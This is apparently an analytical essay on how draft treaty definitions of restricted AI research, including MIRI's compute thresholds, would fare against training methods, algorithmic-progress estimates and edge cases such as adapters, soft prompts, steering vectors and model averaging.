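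The newest kind of training data consists of tasks for models to practise on. For R1, the tasks were mostly maths and coding problems. For V4.1-Flash, each task consists of a problem, a simulated computer to solve it on and a way to check the result. DeepSeek's AI agents build many of these from public code repositories. One agent picks a starting point in a project and decides what a solver should add. Another installs the software and writes the tests. Several more attempt the task, and an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat. DeepSeek also trains its models to write better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness.

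Moonshot ran 51 million simulated computers for K3's reinforcement learning, according to codepointer.

DeepSeek's researchers write that V4.1-Flash's post-training used no new algorithms, and that better tasks and environments account for "essentially all of the observed gains". They think improving tasks and environments is currently much more productive than inventing algorithms. They are judging their own model, but if they are right, a treaty that restricted only new training algorithms would not have covered anything that improved V4.1-Flash after pre-training.

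Restricting data methods is harder because they resemble ordinary editorial work. DeepSeek asks specialists in different fields to help define what makes a text good, as an encyclopaedia's editors do. Textbook publishers turn dense mathematics into study notes, and teachers who write an exam with a marking scheme produce problems and a way to verify the answers. The Reddit users who selected GPT-2's training text did not know they were curating data, and the programmers whose repositories DeepSeek uses may never have intended to help train a model.

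MIRI's definition narrows this somewhat by covering only techniques for curating and generating data that are used in AI development, so it doesn't cover an editor who corrects one article. But a librarian who devises a better way to find duplicate documents has invented a technique that AI developers would want to use, and no one could tell from the technique itself which purpose the librarian had in mind.

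### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI published proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in July 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and video games. In January 2022 the company released InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained with PPO to give answers people rated highly. PPO's critic predicts how well an attempt will score, and the advantage is the actual score minus this prediction. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO also limits each round of changes, typically by giving no further credit once a token's probability has moved about 20% in the favoured direction.

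The critic is often as large as the model itself, which makes it expensive. In February 2024 DeepSeek published the alternative it later used for R1, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It works out each answer's advantage from its reward *r* and the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. If three answers had been right, each would have had an advantage of about 0.58, and the wrong one about −1.73. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a routine one. If all four answers are right, or all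 four wrong, the rewards don't differ and the advantages are zero. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far probabilities can move.

DeepSeek has already modified the formula. Its description of V4.1-Flash's training includes subtracting the mean but does not mention dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, the advantages in the first example would be 0.75 and −0.25. Users can set this model's effort level from 1 to 100, so DeepSeek compares only answers written at the same level and penalises long ones more heavily when the requested effort is low. The company still calls the number of answers the "GRPO group size", so it would be unclear whether a ban on GRPO covered this version, just as it would be unclear which variants a ban on PPO covered.

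With V4, DeepSeek also replaced a stage of reinforcement learning, the final round in which its previous models had trained on a mix of tasks from many fields. For V4, it used GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as maths and coding, then combined them into a single student model through on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and the training program compares its probabilities at each token with those of the specialists and adjusts the student to bring them closer. Because the student learns from the specialists' probabilities instead of from a score for the finished answer, a list of reinforcement learning algorithms might well leave this method out.

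Moonshot did much the same for K3 with nine specialists, according to Diogenes and Oratis.

### From publication to use

| Method | Published | Used in a leading language model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT, June 2018 | 1 year |
| PPO | July 2017 | InstructGPT, January 2022 | 4½ years |
| Many small experts | January 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 4 months |
| Model-rewritten training text | January 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 18 months |
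| GRPO | February 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 3 months |
| Muon | December 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi Delta Attention | October 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 9 months |

The recent gaps are mostly under a year. However, these methods all succeeded, and many others take longer or never catch on. A closed company may also have used some of the successful methods earlier without saying so.

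A method's publication date is a poor guide to when it was invented, especially if the company that invented it planned to use it. DeepSeek published GRPO and its small experts, but could have been using them privately for months before then. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, though he warns that companies tend to cite their own work.

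These gaps are short for a regulator. An American agency that needed most of a year to revise a category of restricted research would have finished too late for four of the seven methods in the table, even if it had started the day each was published. MIRI's technical body could act faster, but only on methods it knew about.

Closed companies make these changes harder to track. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, training method and dataset construction. Barnett, who works at MIRI, limited his catalogue to open models and says it therefore misses methods that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind developed and kept secret. Moonshot acknowledged in *Kimi K3* (2026) that its model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are both closed. A list compiled from public reports would thus be least reliable for the most capable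 models.

Open developers also disclose their methods selectively. DeepSeek publishes V4.1-Flash's new optimiser line by line but describes its training text only in general terms, although it credits better data with much of the improvement. To keep a list up to date, the technical body would need the power to make companies disclose their methods.

### Three lists

Suppose drafters had listed the main methods for building language models by name at the end of 2017, 2022 and 2024. We can compare each list with the methods DeepSeek used in V4 and Moonshot used in K3 in 2026.

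| End of | A well-informed list | Methods in V4 or K3 that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | LSTMs, transformers, mixture-of-experts layers; Adam; labelled datasets; PPO | Large-scale filtering of web text, model-written training data, and everything in the two rows below |
| 2022 | Adds web filtering, AdamW, better ways to divide training among chips, and PPO with human ratings | Many small experts, GRPO, and everything in the row below |
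| 2024 | Adds many small experts, GRPO and model-written training data | Muon, Kimi Delta Attention, V4's compressed attention, and on-policy distillation to combine specialists |

The 2017 list does better than one might expect, because it includes the transformer and mixture-of-experts layers, which are still the basis of both models, and Adam, whose variant AdamW still trains parts of V4. But a developer barred from using anything on the 2024 list could have switched at once to Muon, which Jordan and colleagues published three weeks before the end of that year, when few drafters would have heard of it. Within 19 months, the 2024 list would have missed the main optimiser and the main form of attention in both models.

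MIRI's definition lasts longer because its examples are kinds of method rather than specific techniques. "Optimisers" covers Muon and "architectures" covers Kimi Delta Attention, although both are newer than most of today's techniques. But the kinds of method also change over time. Drafters in 2017 would probably have thought of architectures and optimisers, but might not have thought of generating training data, which few people then did for language models.

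Barnett sorts 36 pre-training innovations into six categories, two of which have no obvious counterpart among the examples in MIRI's definition. One consists of techniques that make each training step more efficient, such as FlashAttention (2022), which gives the same result as ordinary attention but moves less data around the chip. The other is scaling laws. In 2022, for example, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Developers could act on this finding by training smaller models on more text, without a new architecture, optimiser or data technique.

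The phrase "includes but is not limited to" covers most of these omissions, because FlashAttention and every method in the table's last column are clearly methods used in AI development. It is less clear whether the phrase covers the DeepMind finding, because a government could argue that a recommendation about model size is a fact about training, not a method. The phrase extends the list but doesn't define "method", so it also leaves the case of the librarian with the duplicate documents unresolved.

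The phrase also can't help with the approved-techniques list in MIRI's report draft, which has to name what developers may use. V4 shows how often that list would need updating. Besides introducing a new attention mechanism, optimiser and distillation stage, DeepSeek changed how the router scores experts, how the early layers choose them and how information passes between layers. When the model's error kept jumping suddenly during training, the researchers found that they could stop this by choosing each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters, though they admit that they don't fully understand why it works.

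Training V4's larger model took roughly 10^25 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, about ten times MIRI's ceiling, so the treaty would have forbidden it anyway. But a legal training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP could have similar problems. Its developers would have to stop, explain a remedy they did not themselves understand to American and Chinese officials, and wait for both governments to approve it.

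## How far better methods weaken a fixed limit on computing power

The more computing power new methods save, the faster they weaken a limit on it. If the savings are small, a treaty that regulates only computing power can remain effective by occasionally lowering its limit. MIRI's researchers expect the savings to be large, and much of their case for restricting research depends on this.

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is 2 if a new method needs half the computing power of the old one. Researchers estimate it in two ways. Some run experiments in which they train similar models with the old and new methods and compare how much computing power each needs. Others use data on models that companies have already trained, estimate how much of the improvement came from larger training runs, and attribute the rest to better methods. Experiments can isolate a single method,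 but they are usually small because large runs are expensive. The statistical approach covers large models, but developers tended to adopt better methods and more chips at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### A threefold fall each year

Most discussions start from a statistical estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and compared how well each predicted standard samples of text. In their main formula, a model's error is

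L = A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They assumed that better methods make every parameter and token count for more each year, as if N and D were growing exponentially. The growth rates that best fitted the data imply that the computing power needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, and people usually round it to three.

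The transformer's compute-equivalent gain, estimated from the same data, is 7.2. That is nearly two years of average progress, but the confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7.

Other figures are also close to three, but they are weaker support than they seem. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two beside the estimate from Ho and colleagues. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the other is based on the falling price of using models rather than the cost of training them.

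The 2024 estimate also has a statistical weakness because it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is untrue. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the result much too high or too low. Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a later review, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

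### What threefold progress would do to MIRI's limits

The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's report draft would leave unmonitored can perform 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second at their full rated speed. At that speed, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would take about a week, and one of 10^24 FLOP would take two years. Real training is slower, but inspectors would be wise to assume the chips run at full speed.

Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year after the treaty is signed. Three years after signing, a run of about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP would match one that took 10^24 FLOP at signing, and the same 16 chips would finish it in 27 days. The run would still be illegal without approval, but inspectors would not be monitoring those chips. A little over four years after signing, the equivalent run would fall below 10^22 FLOP and need no approval.

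Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters. To ensure that an unmonitored cluster still needed two years, they would have to cut the size limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to five after one year, and to one after two and a half years.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) separates this problem from the easier one of legal runs in monitored data centres, where governments need only lower the limit. He cites estimates of yearly progress from 3-fold to 60-fold, and concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That seems too pessimistic if progress is only 3-fold a year. Six months of progress at that rate would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of only 1.7, which would matter little unless the limit was already very close to the amount needed to train a dangerous model.

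### Gains that depend on the size of the run

The arithmetic above assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing power in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that this assumption might be wrong, and Gundlach and colleagues tested it in November 2025 in a paper they have since revised.

Compounded from 2012 to 2023, the 2024 estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular methods by swapping the components of a small transformer for older versions, one at a time. Most of the newer versions improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern transformer with all the newer components, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times as much. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts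 layers, tokenizers and better data brought the total gain to a factor of about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. The transformers' advantage widened as the runs grew. There is a simple mathematical reason. If the avoidable part of the old method's error falls in proportion to C^(−a), and the new method's falls in proportion to C^(−b) with b larger than a, the compute-equivalent gain is proportional to

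C^(1 − a/b)

The saving from switching to transformers grows with the amount of training compute, so the transformer has no single compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Training smaller models on more text, as DeepMind recommended, cut it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted cut it by a factor of 2.6. Together, these changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year.

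If this is right, part of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries came from using a few discoveries at ever larger scale. A ceiling on computing power would stop that part. Developers confined to 10^24 FLOP already have the transformer's benefit at that scale, so they could improve only by finding something new. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow when measured against ordinary transformers, because that advantage stays at a factor of two. They conclude that limits on computing power, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow progress in methods.

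Two facts weaken this as an argument for regulating computing power alone. The runs in which Gundlach and colleagues found less than 100-fold gains used around 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, about a millionth of MIRI's lower threshold. Near that threshold, they estimate a 2.1-fold gain per year. That estimate also depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes in its review that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the curves have to hold over a further increase of more than 100,000-fold. A small error in either slope would change the estimate a great deal.

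### Estimates from newer models

The 2024 estimate covers only the period up to 2023 and leaves out post-training, which has since become much more important. Newer estimates include at least some post-training, and most are higher than the 2024 one.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to deal with the fact that AI tests become too easy within a year or two. They placed 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. They then related capability to the FLOP used in training, F:

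capability = k log F + b

Here b is the quality of the methods and data. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models at several sizes with the same methods, so comparing those sizes gives k, which averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But the value of k comes from only 12 models. One Llama generation implies a yearly factor of 4 and another implies 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The paper also assumes that gains do not depend on scale, because there was too little data to test this.

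On the common scale, the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units of capability a year from more computing power and better methods combined. With computing power held constant, better methods would still have added about 0.3 units a year. By this rough estimate, a perfectly enforced ceiling on computing power would have cut the pace by a little less than half, or by more if it also slowed research.

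Aaron Scher of MIRI used a simpler approach in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). For each level of capability, Scher found the smallest training run that had reached it so far and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Results for individual levels varied widely, from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Readers objected that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and that newer models make up for smaller training runs by reasoning for longer when they answer. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

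One of Scher's examples is a small Qwen3 model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. It outperformed a much larger Qwen2.5 model from seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. The two were close in ability even before the newer model was trained to reason at length. In less than eight months, Alibaba had reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability from well above MIRI's ceiling to just below it.

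Scher calls this "catch-up" progress, to distinguish it from progress at the frontier. Catching up is easier because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one that already has the ability they want. MIRI's agreement would leave existing models running, so developers could still do this, but they would mostly reproduce abilities that the agreement already allows. Anyone trying to build something more dangerous than every existing model would have no such model to train on. Catch-up rates therefore probably overstate how quickly a limit set today would fail. They would be the right rates if somebody had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model and others were trying to copy it.

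*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a single broad test. After accounting for the size of the training run and the skill of the developer, it found that methods shared across the industry reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the early and late parts of that period. This is a factor of about 3.5 a year, measured between the midpoints of the two parts.

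Mertens and colleagues' figures for modest abilities are more worrying for a treaty. The smallest run with which a major developer reached a score of 15% (after correcting for lucky guesses) fell from about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^21, a factor of 50 in roughly two years. Under MIRI's thresholds, the earlier run would have needed approval, but anyone with 16 H100s could have done the later one in two days without it. When small developers were included, the factor was close to 8,000.

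Differences in scale and in the kinds of savings counted may explain why these small models showed large savings while Gundlach and colleagues found small gains in small runs. The smallest of these models from a major developer was trained in a run thousands of times larger than Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Mertens and colleagues also counted savings from better data and from training on larger models' outputs, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

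The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han measured how much better training text and better model designs each reduce the computing power needed (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han, 2026). They took a published model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Over the whole period, better text reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12 and better designs by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, which is less than multiplying the two gains would suggest. A research ban that covered architectures and optimisers but not data would have missed the larger share of this progress. The experiment did not include text written by models, and its largest runs were a thousandth of MIRI's lower threshold, so the rate could well be higher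 at the sizes a treaty would regulate.

Epoch AI's review estimates the overall rate, including post-training, at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. The table applies these estimates to MIRI's limits, again assuming 16 H100s running at full speed.

| Source | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10^24 FLOP run, after three years | Years until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 |
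|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.57-fold | 6 months | 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 79 days | 6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 27 days | 4 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 3 days | 2½ |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 18 hours | 2 |
| Scher, median for catching up | 16-fold | 4 hours | 1½ |

For a five-year halt, the choice of estimate matters a great deal. At the slowest rate, 1.57-fold a year, governments could keep up by lowering the ceiling about tenfold, which a treaty limited to computing power could probably manage. At threefold progress a year, they would have to lower it by a factor of 243, to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. For the decades-long halt that MIRI thinks may be necessary, the choice matters much less, because even the slowest rate would compound to a factor of about 8,000 in 20 years. A single H100 could then do in a day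 and a half what takes a 10^24 FLOP run today. Without restrictions on research, a limit on computing power could last that long only if it also slowed progress far below any rate yet measured.

### Inventing methods with few chips

In 2025, Barnett examined whether limits on computing power would slow progress in methods. He estimated how much computing power researchers had used in the papers that introduced 36 pre-training innovations, all used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with hardware no faster than eight H100s, and about half within the total FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concluded that limits on computing power alone were unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

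MIRI's draft is looser than the limits he tested. It would leave twice as many chips unmonitored, and its thresholds apply to each training run, not to a whole project, so a laboratory could run any number of experiments that each use just under 10^22 FLOP. The Google researchers who invented the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for all the experiments in their paper, which sixteen H100s could repeat in about 42 minutes.

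Barnett's conclusion sounds like the opposite of the one Gundlach and colleagues reached because they measured different things. Barnett estimated how much computing power it took to invent a method, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much the method saved once developers used it at a given size. The transformer fits both findings, since it took little computing power to invent and saved far more in the large training runs of 2023 than in small experiments. Under a strict limit in 2017, Google could still have invented it, but nobody could have done the large runs in which it saves the most.

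Inventing other methods took far more computing power. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to show that developers were training models on too little text, then confirmed the result with a run of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would need approval under MIRI's draft. Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, so the half that needed few chips could account for much more or much less than half of the total saving in computing power.

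Barnett's estimates also leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale. He began with methods already known to have succeeded, whereas researchers under a limit would have to find out which of their ideas were worth keeping, and many ideas that work in small runs fail in large ones. If a treaty limited only computing power, this would be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because researchers could still test an idea in runs of up to 10^24 FLOP and could not legally use it in larger ones.

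*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting limit on computing power might also lead developers to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some university laboratories do now. Large companies have had little reason to look for such methods, so the slow rate that Patel and Han measured may partly reflect a lack of effort. Nearly all the historical estimates also come from years when people did most of the research. Barnett warned in 2026 that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

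### Measuring progress under a real limit

No leading company has worked under a fixed limit on computing power, so the historical record cannot show how much one would slow research. An experiment could narrow the range of estimates.

Part of it would repeat Patel and Han's work at the sizes a treaty would regulate. Researchers would train each year's best published recipe, including its post-training, with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. They would do each run with and without text generated by larger models, to separate catching up with those models from original progress. At the prices Heim and Koessler gave for 2024, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, so testing eight recipes this way would cost about $12 million, plus tuning. The results would show whether gains grow with scale between MIRI's two thresholds.

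That still would not show how researchers behave when they cannot get more chips. To find out, a funder could recruit teams of similar ability, give some of them 16 H100s each and others several thousand, and pay them all to reduce the computing power needed to reach a fixed set of abilities. Every six months, independent evaluators would test each team's best methods at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The teams with few chips would be barred from reading the other teams' results or new outside papers, so that they could not borrow discoveries made with more computing power. All the teams would need access to the same AI assistants. The difference between the two groups' yearly gains would be a direct estimate of how much a limit slows research.

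Even a well-run experiment could miss rare leaps in methods. If something as important as the transformer appears about once a decade, there is roughly a three-in-four chance that none will appear during a three-year trial. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about such leaps because they might come with little warning. If progress were steady, officials could see the limit weakening and lower it in time, but a single discovery could make the limit unsafe before they noticed.

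## Why the definition covers changes to parameters and leaves out prompting

A sudden leap could also come from methods that the MIRI drafts don't cover. Both definitions exclude methods that "do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting", and neither gives a reason. Scher and colleagues comment at length on other terms in the same article, including AI and computing capacity, but not on this exclusion. The possible reasons below are reconstructed from their notes on later articles, and the drafters may have had others in mind.

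### Reasons the drafters might give

Inspectors can tell training from inference by the hardware. Chips need very fast connections during training because they must constantly exchange gradients or updated parameters. Chips that only run a finished model exchange far less. *Article VII* of the book draft would therefore let the technical body limit how fast data can pass between chips. According to its notes, chips joined by slow cables could run a model but not train one with the algorithms of 2025. Inspectors could check the cables without reading anyone's conversations. However, Google DeepMind has a training method that needs only about a hundredth of the usual communication, which weakens this test.

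The hardware test is a good reason to exempt inference from the limits on training runs, but a poor reason to exempt prompting from the research restrictions, because measuring the traffic between chips won't reveal whether somebody has invented a prompting method or an optimiser. Scher (2026) similarly writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that monitoring software could look for training if a treaty simply banned all new training, but that most realistic definitions of restricted research "would not be so simple to enforce".

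The drafters also want people to keep using the models they already have. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They expect many of these models' parameters to be freely available, so governments could not stop people from running them but could stop large modifications. Both drafts also treat continued use of AI chips as a reward for joining the treaty. A ban on better prompting would take away part of that reward, since a model's usefulness depends heavily on how people prompt it.

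More than a billion people use AI, nearly all of them by prompting. Someone who notices that a chatbot does better when told to list its assumptions has found a prompting method, and can share it in one sentence. To enforce a ban on such discoveries, governments would have to read private conversations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures" than their controls on training.

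These reasons are weaker if existing models are dangerous to run, because governments would then have to control inference anyway. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. In June 2026, however, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Scher suggests, among other measures, having software scan prompts and outputs for restricted research. New prompting methods would still be legal under that arrangement, but the exemption would no longer protect people's conversations from inspection.

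### Inference methods in the two drafts

The drafts are inconsistent about inference. In their notes on Article VIII, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition "would need to cover all research" that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, and they include advances in inference algorithms as well as in pre-training and post-training. Other researchers use similarly broad terms. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025), for example, lists inference code and scaffolding among the algorithms that can improve a model's performance. Article VIII of the book draft restricts certain improvements in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", and using a model means running inference.

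The status of speculative decoding depends on how broadly one reads the drafts. In this technique, a small model quickly guesses the next several tokens, and a large model checks all the guesses at once, which takes less time than writing the tokens one by one. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects. Users get answers of the same quality sooner, and neither model's parameters change. Research to improve speculative decoding is restricted if the drafts cover inference algorithms, but allowed if the exclusion applies.

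In the book draft, the exclusion of methods that don't change parameters should prevail, because Article VIII restricts improvements only to methods "as defined in Article II", and that definition leaves them out. The words "deployment, or use" still have a purpose, because they cover changes to the architecture or training that make a finished model cheaper to run, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention, and better ways to distil a large model into a small one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the gains in inference efficiency to distillation, so this narrow reading would still restrict much of the research that has made models cheaper to use.

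The report draft is less clear. Its list of restricted research mentions methods for *training* general-purpose systems, which would leave out speculative decoding. But the list follows a general test that covers any research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and the word "includes" suggests that the list only gives examples. A government could argue that a powerful inference method meets the general test, and cite the drafters' notes in support. The narrow reading is more defensible because the drafters chose the word "training" in the operative text, and a researcher shouldn't face prison for something that only the notes mention.

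A treaty that leaves prompting research alone needs a way to detect whether that research becomes dangerous. In their notes on Article XIII, Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. However, Article XIII of the book draft lets the technical body require tests only of models "created via declared training or post-training" within the treaty's limits, and the report draft has the same wording. Neither draft gives the body a clear right to test a model that a company finished before the treaty, which is the kind of old model the notes describe.

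### One change, two places to store it

Whether a method changes a model's parameters can depend on where a developer saves the result. The drafts have a separate definition of a training run, which determines what counts towards the FLOP limits. The book draft and the report draft both define a training run as any computation that "optimizes an AI's parameters" using gradients or some other search or learning method. They describe parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", with weights and biases as examples.

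Full fine-tuning, in which the optimiser can adjust every parameter, is the easy case. It changes the parameters and is a training run.

An adapter can achieve much the same thing more cheaply. The developer freezes a matrix of weights, W, and trains two much thinner matrices, A and B, to go with it. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If A has eight rows and B has eight columns, they contain 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. The developer can save A and B in a separate file, as on the left of the equation, or merge them into W, as on the right. A developer that kept them separate could claim that it had not changed the trained model's parameters. That claim should fail, and training A and B is certainly a training run, because both are weights in the model that answers users.

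Soft prompts are harder to classify. A model first turns each token of an ordinary prompt into a list of numbers, called a vector. To make a soft prompt, a developer skips the words and puts, say, 20 vectors in front of the user's input. An optimiser then adjusts them to reduce the model's error on some task, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The finished vectors usually don't correspond to any readable text.

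A soft prompt is a set of vectors that a developer makes in the same way as an adapter but gives to the model as input, like an ordinary prompt, so the exclusion seems to apply. Making one is a training run only if the vectors count as parameters. They probably do under the drafters' broad description, since they influence how information passes through every later layer, but an ordinary prompt does this too.

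With a steering vector, the same effect can fall on either side of the line. Researchers might run a model on a hundred honest answers and a hundred dishonest ones, record one layer's output each time, and subtract the dishonest average from the honest one. Adding the difference, v, to that layer's output while the model runs may make its answers more honest. If the layer computes Wx + b, where b is a list of parameters called the bias, then

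(Wx + b) + v = Wx + (b + v)

Suppose Wx is (5, 1) for some input, the bias b is (1, 0) and the steering vector v is (0, 2). Without steering, the output is (6, 1), and adding v makes it (6, 3). The researchers could instead replace b with b + v, which is (1, 2), and run the model normally. The output would be (5, 1) + (1, 2), which is also (6, 3). The two approaches give the same results for every input, so nobody could tell from the model's answers which one the researchers had used. But only replacing b changes the model's parameters.

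This equivalence requires v to be the same for every token. If software switches v on for some tokens and off for others, a fixed bias can't reproduce the effect. Many current language models have no biases in most of their layers, but a developer could add one.

If v comes from subtracting averages, neither version is a training run, because subtraction doesn't optimise anything. If an optimiser found v, the version with v saved in the bias would be a training run, and the other version arguably would be too. The definition of a training run therefore depends mainly on how the researchers found v, unlike the definition of methods, which depends on where they put it.

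### Changing parameters without training

Developers can also change a model's parameters with simple arithmetic. If they have fine-tuned one copy of a model for maths and another for coding, they can average each parameter in one copy with the matching parameter in the other. The new model often keeps much of both skills, as long as the copies started from the same original. For a model the size of R1, averaging takes about 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of what R1 uses to generate a thousand-token answer. Averaging isn't a training run unless the developers search for the best proportions in which to mix the copies.

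The drafts don't specify whether the FLOP used to train the copies counts toward an averaged model's total. A developer could fine-tune ten copies with 9 × 10^21 FLOP each and average them all. No single run would need approval, although together they would use nine times the approval threshold. The averaged model might well be worse than one trained in a single long run, but the technical body should still add up the FLOP from all the copies, or developers could use averaging to avoid the limit.

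Compression makes a model smaller, in the simplest case by rounding its parameters. At 16 bits each, R1's 671 billion parameters need 1,342 gigabytes. That is slightly more than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the report draft leaves unmonitored. Rounding each parameter to four bits cuts the total to about 336 gigabytes, which would fit on five H100s.

A definition based on parameter changes can restrict a method that adds no new ability and exempt one that does. Rounding a model's parameters changes nearly all of them, but is meant to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. It counts as a training run only if the developer then retrains the model to repair the damage. Under the book draft, inventing a better way to round would probably still be restricted research, because it makes AI more efficient to use. Inventing a prompt that made the same model much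 better at chemistry would not be restricted.

### Learning during use and writing training data

A model can also learn while people use it. A scaffold may save notes as text and include them in later prompts, which changes no parameters. In test-time training, a program adjusts the model's parameters to suit the document or problem at hand, and may discard the adjustments afterwards. Each adjustment is a very small training run. The drafts do not make clear whether a company's millions of adjustments to one model count as millions of small runs or a single large one.

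Kimi K3 makes the boundary between learning and inference harder to find. As K3 reads a document, many of its attention layers keep updating the running matrix S. Leaving out the fading of old entries, the update for a token with key k and value y is

S ← S − βk(kᵀS − yᵀ)

where β is a step size. The expression in brackets is the gap between what S currently returns for that key and what it should return. Multiplying the gap by k gives the slope of half the squared error, so the update has the same form as the simplest kind of optimiser. S also affects how information passes through the network. Read literally, the definition could make K3 perform a training run whenever it reads a document. The sensible answer is that S is temporary and disappears when the model finishes, but neither draft requires a change to last.

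Prompting one model can also lead to changes in another. Suppose a developer finds that a model solves more problems when told to try five approaches and compare the answers. The developer trains a new model on the first model's solutions, and the new model learns to solve similar problems without those instructions. Repeating this cycle is called iterated distillation. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warns that iterated distillation may speed up progress towards AGI. The report adds that policymakers may know less about the best models if companies use more inference during training.

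The definition names "data generation" as a method but excludes prompting, so it is ambiguous about prompts used to generate training data. The better reading is that the whole procedure counts, because the developer uses it to set a model's parameters. But someone who publishes the five-approaches prompt can't know whether readers will use it for homework or to generate training data.

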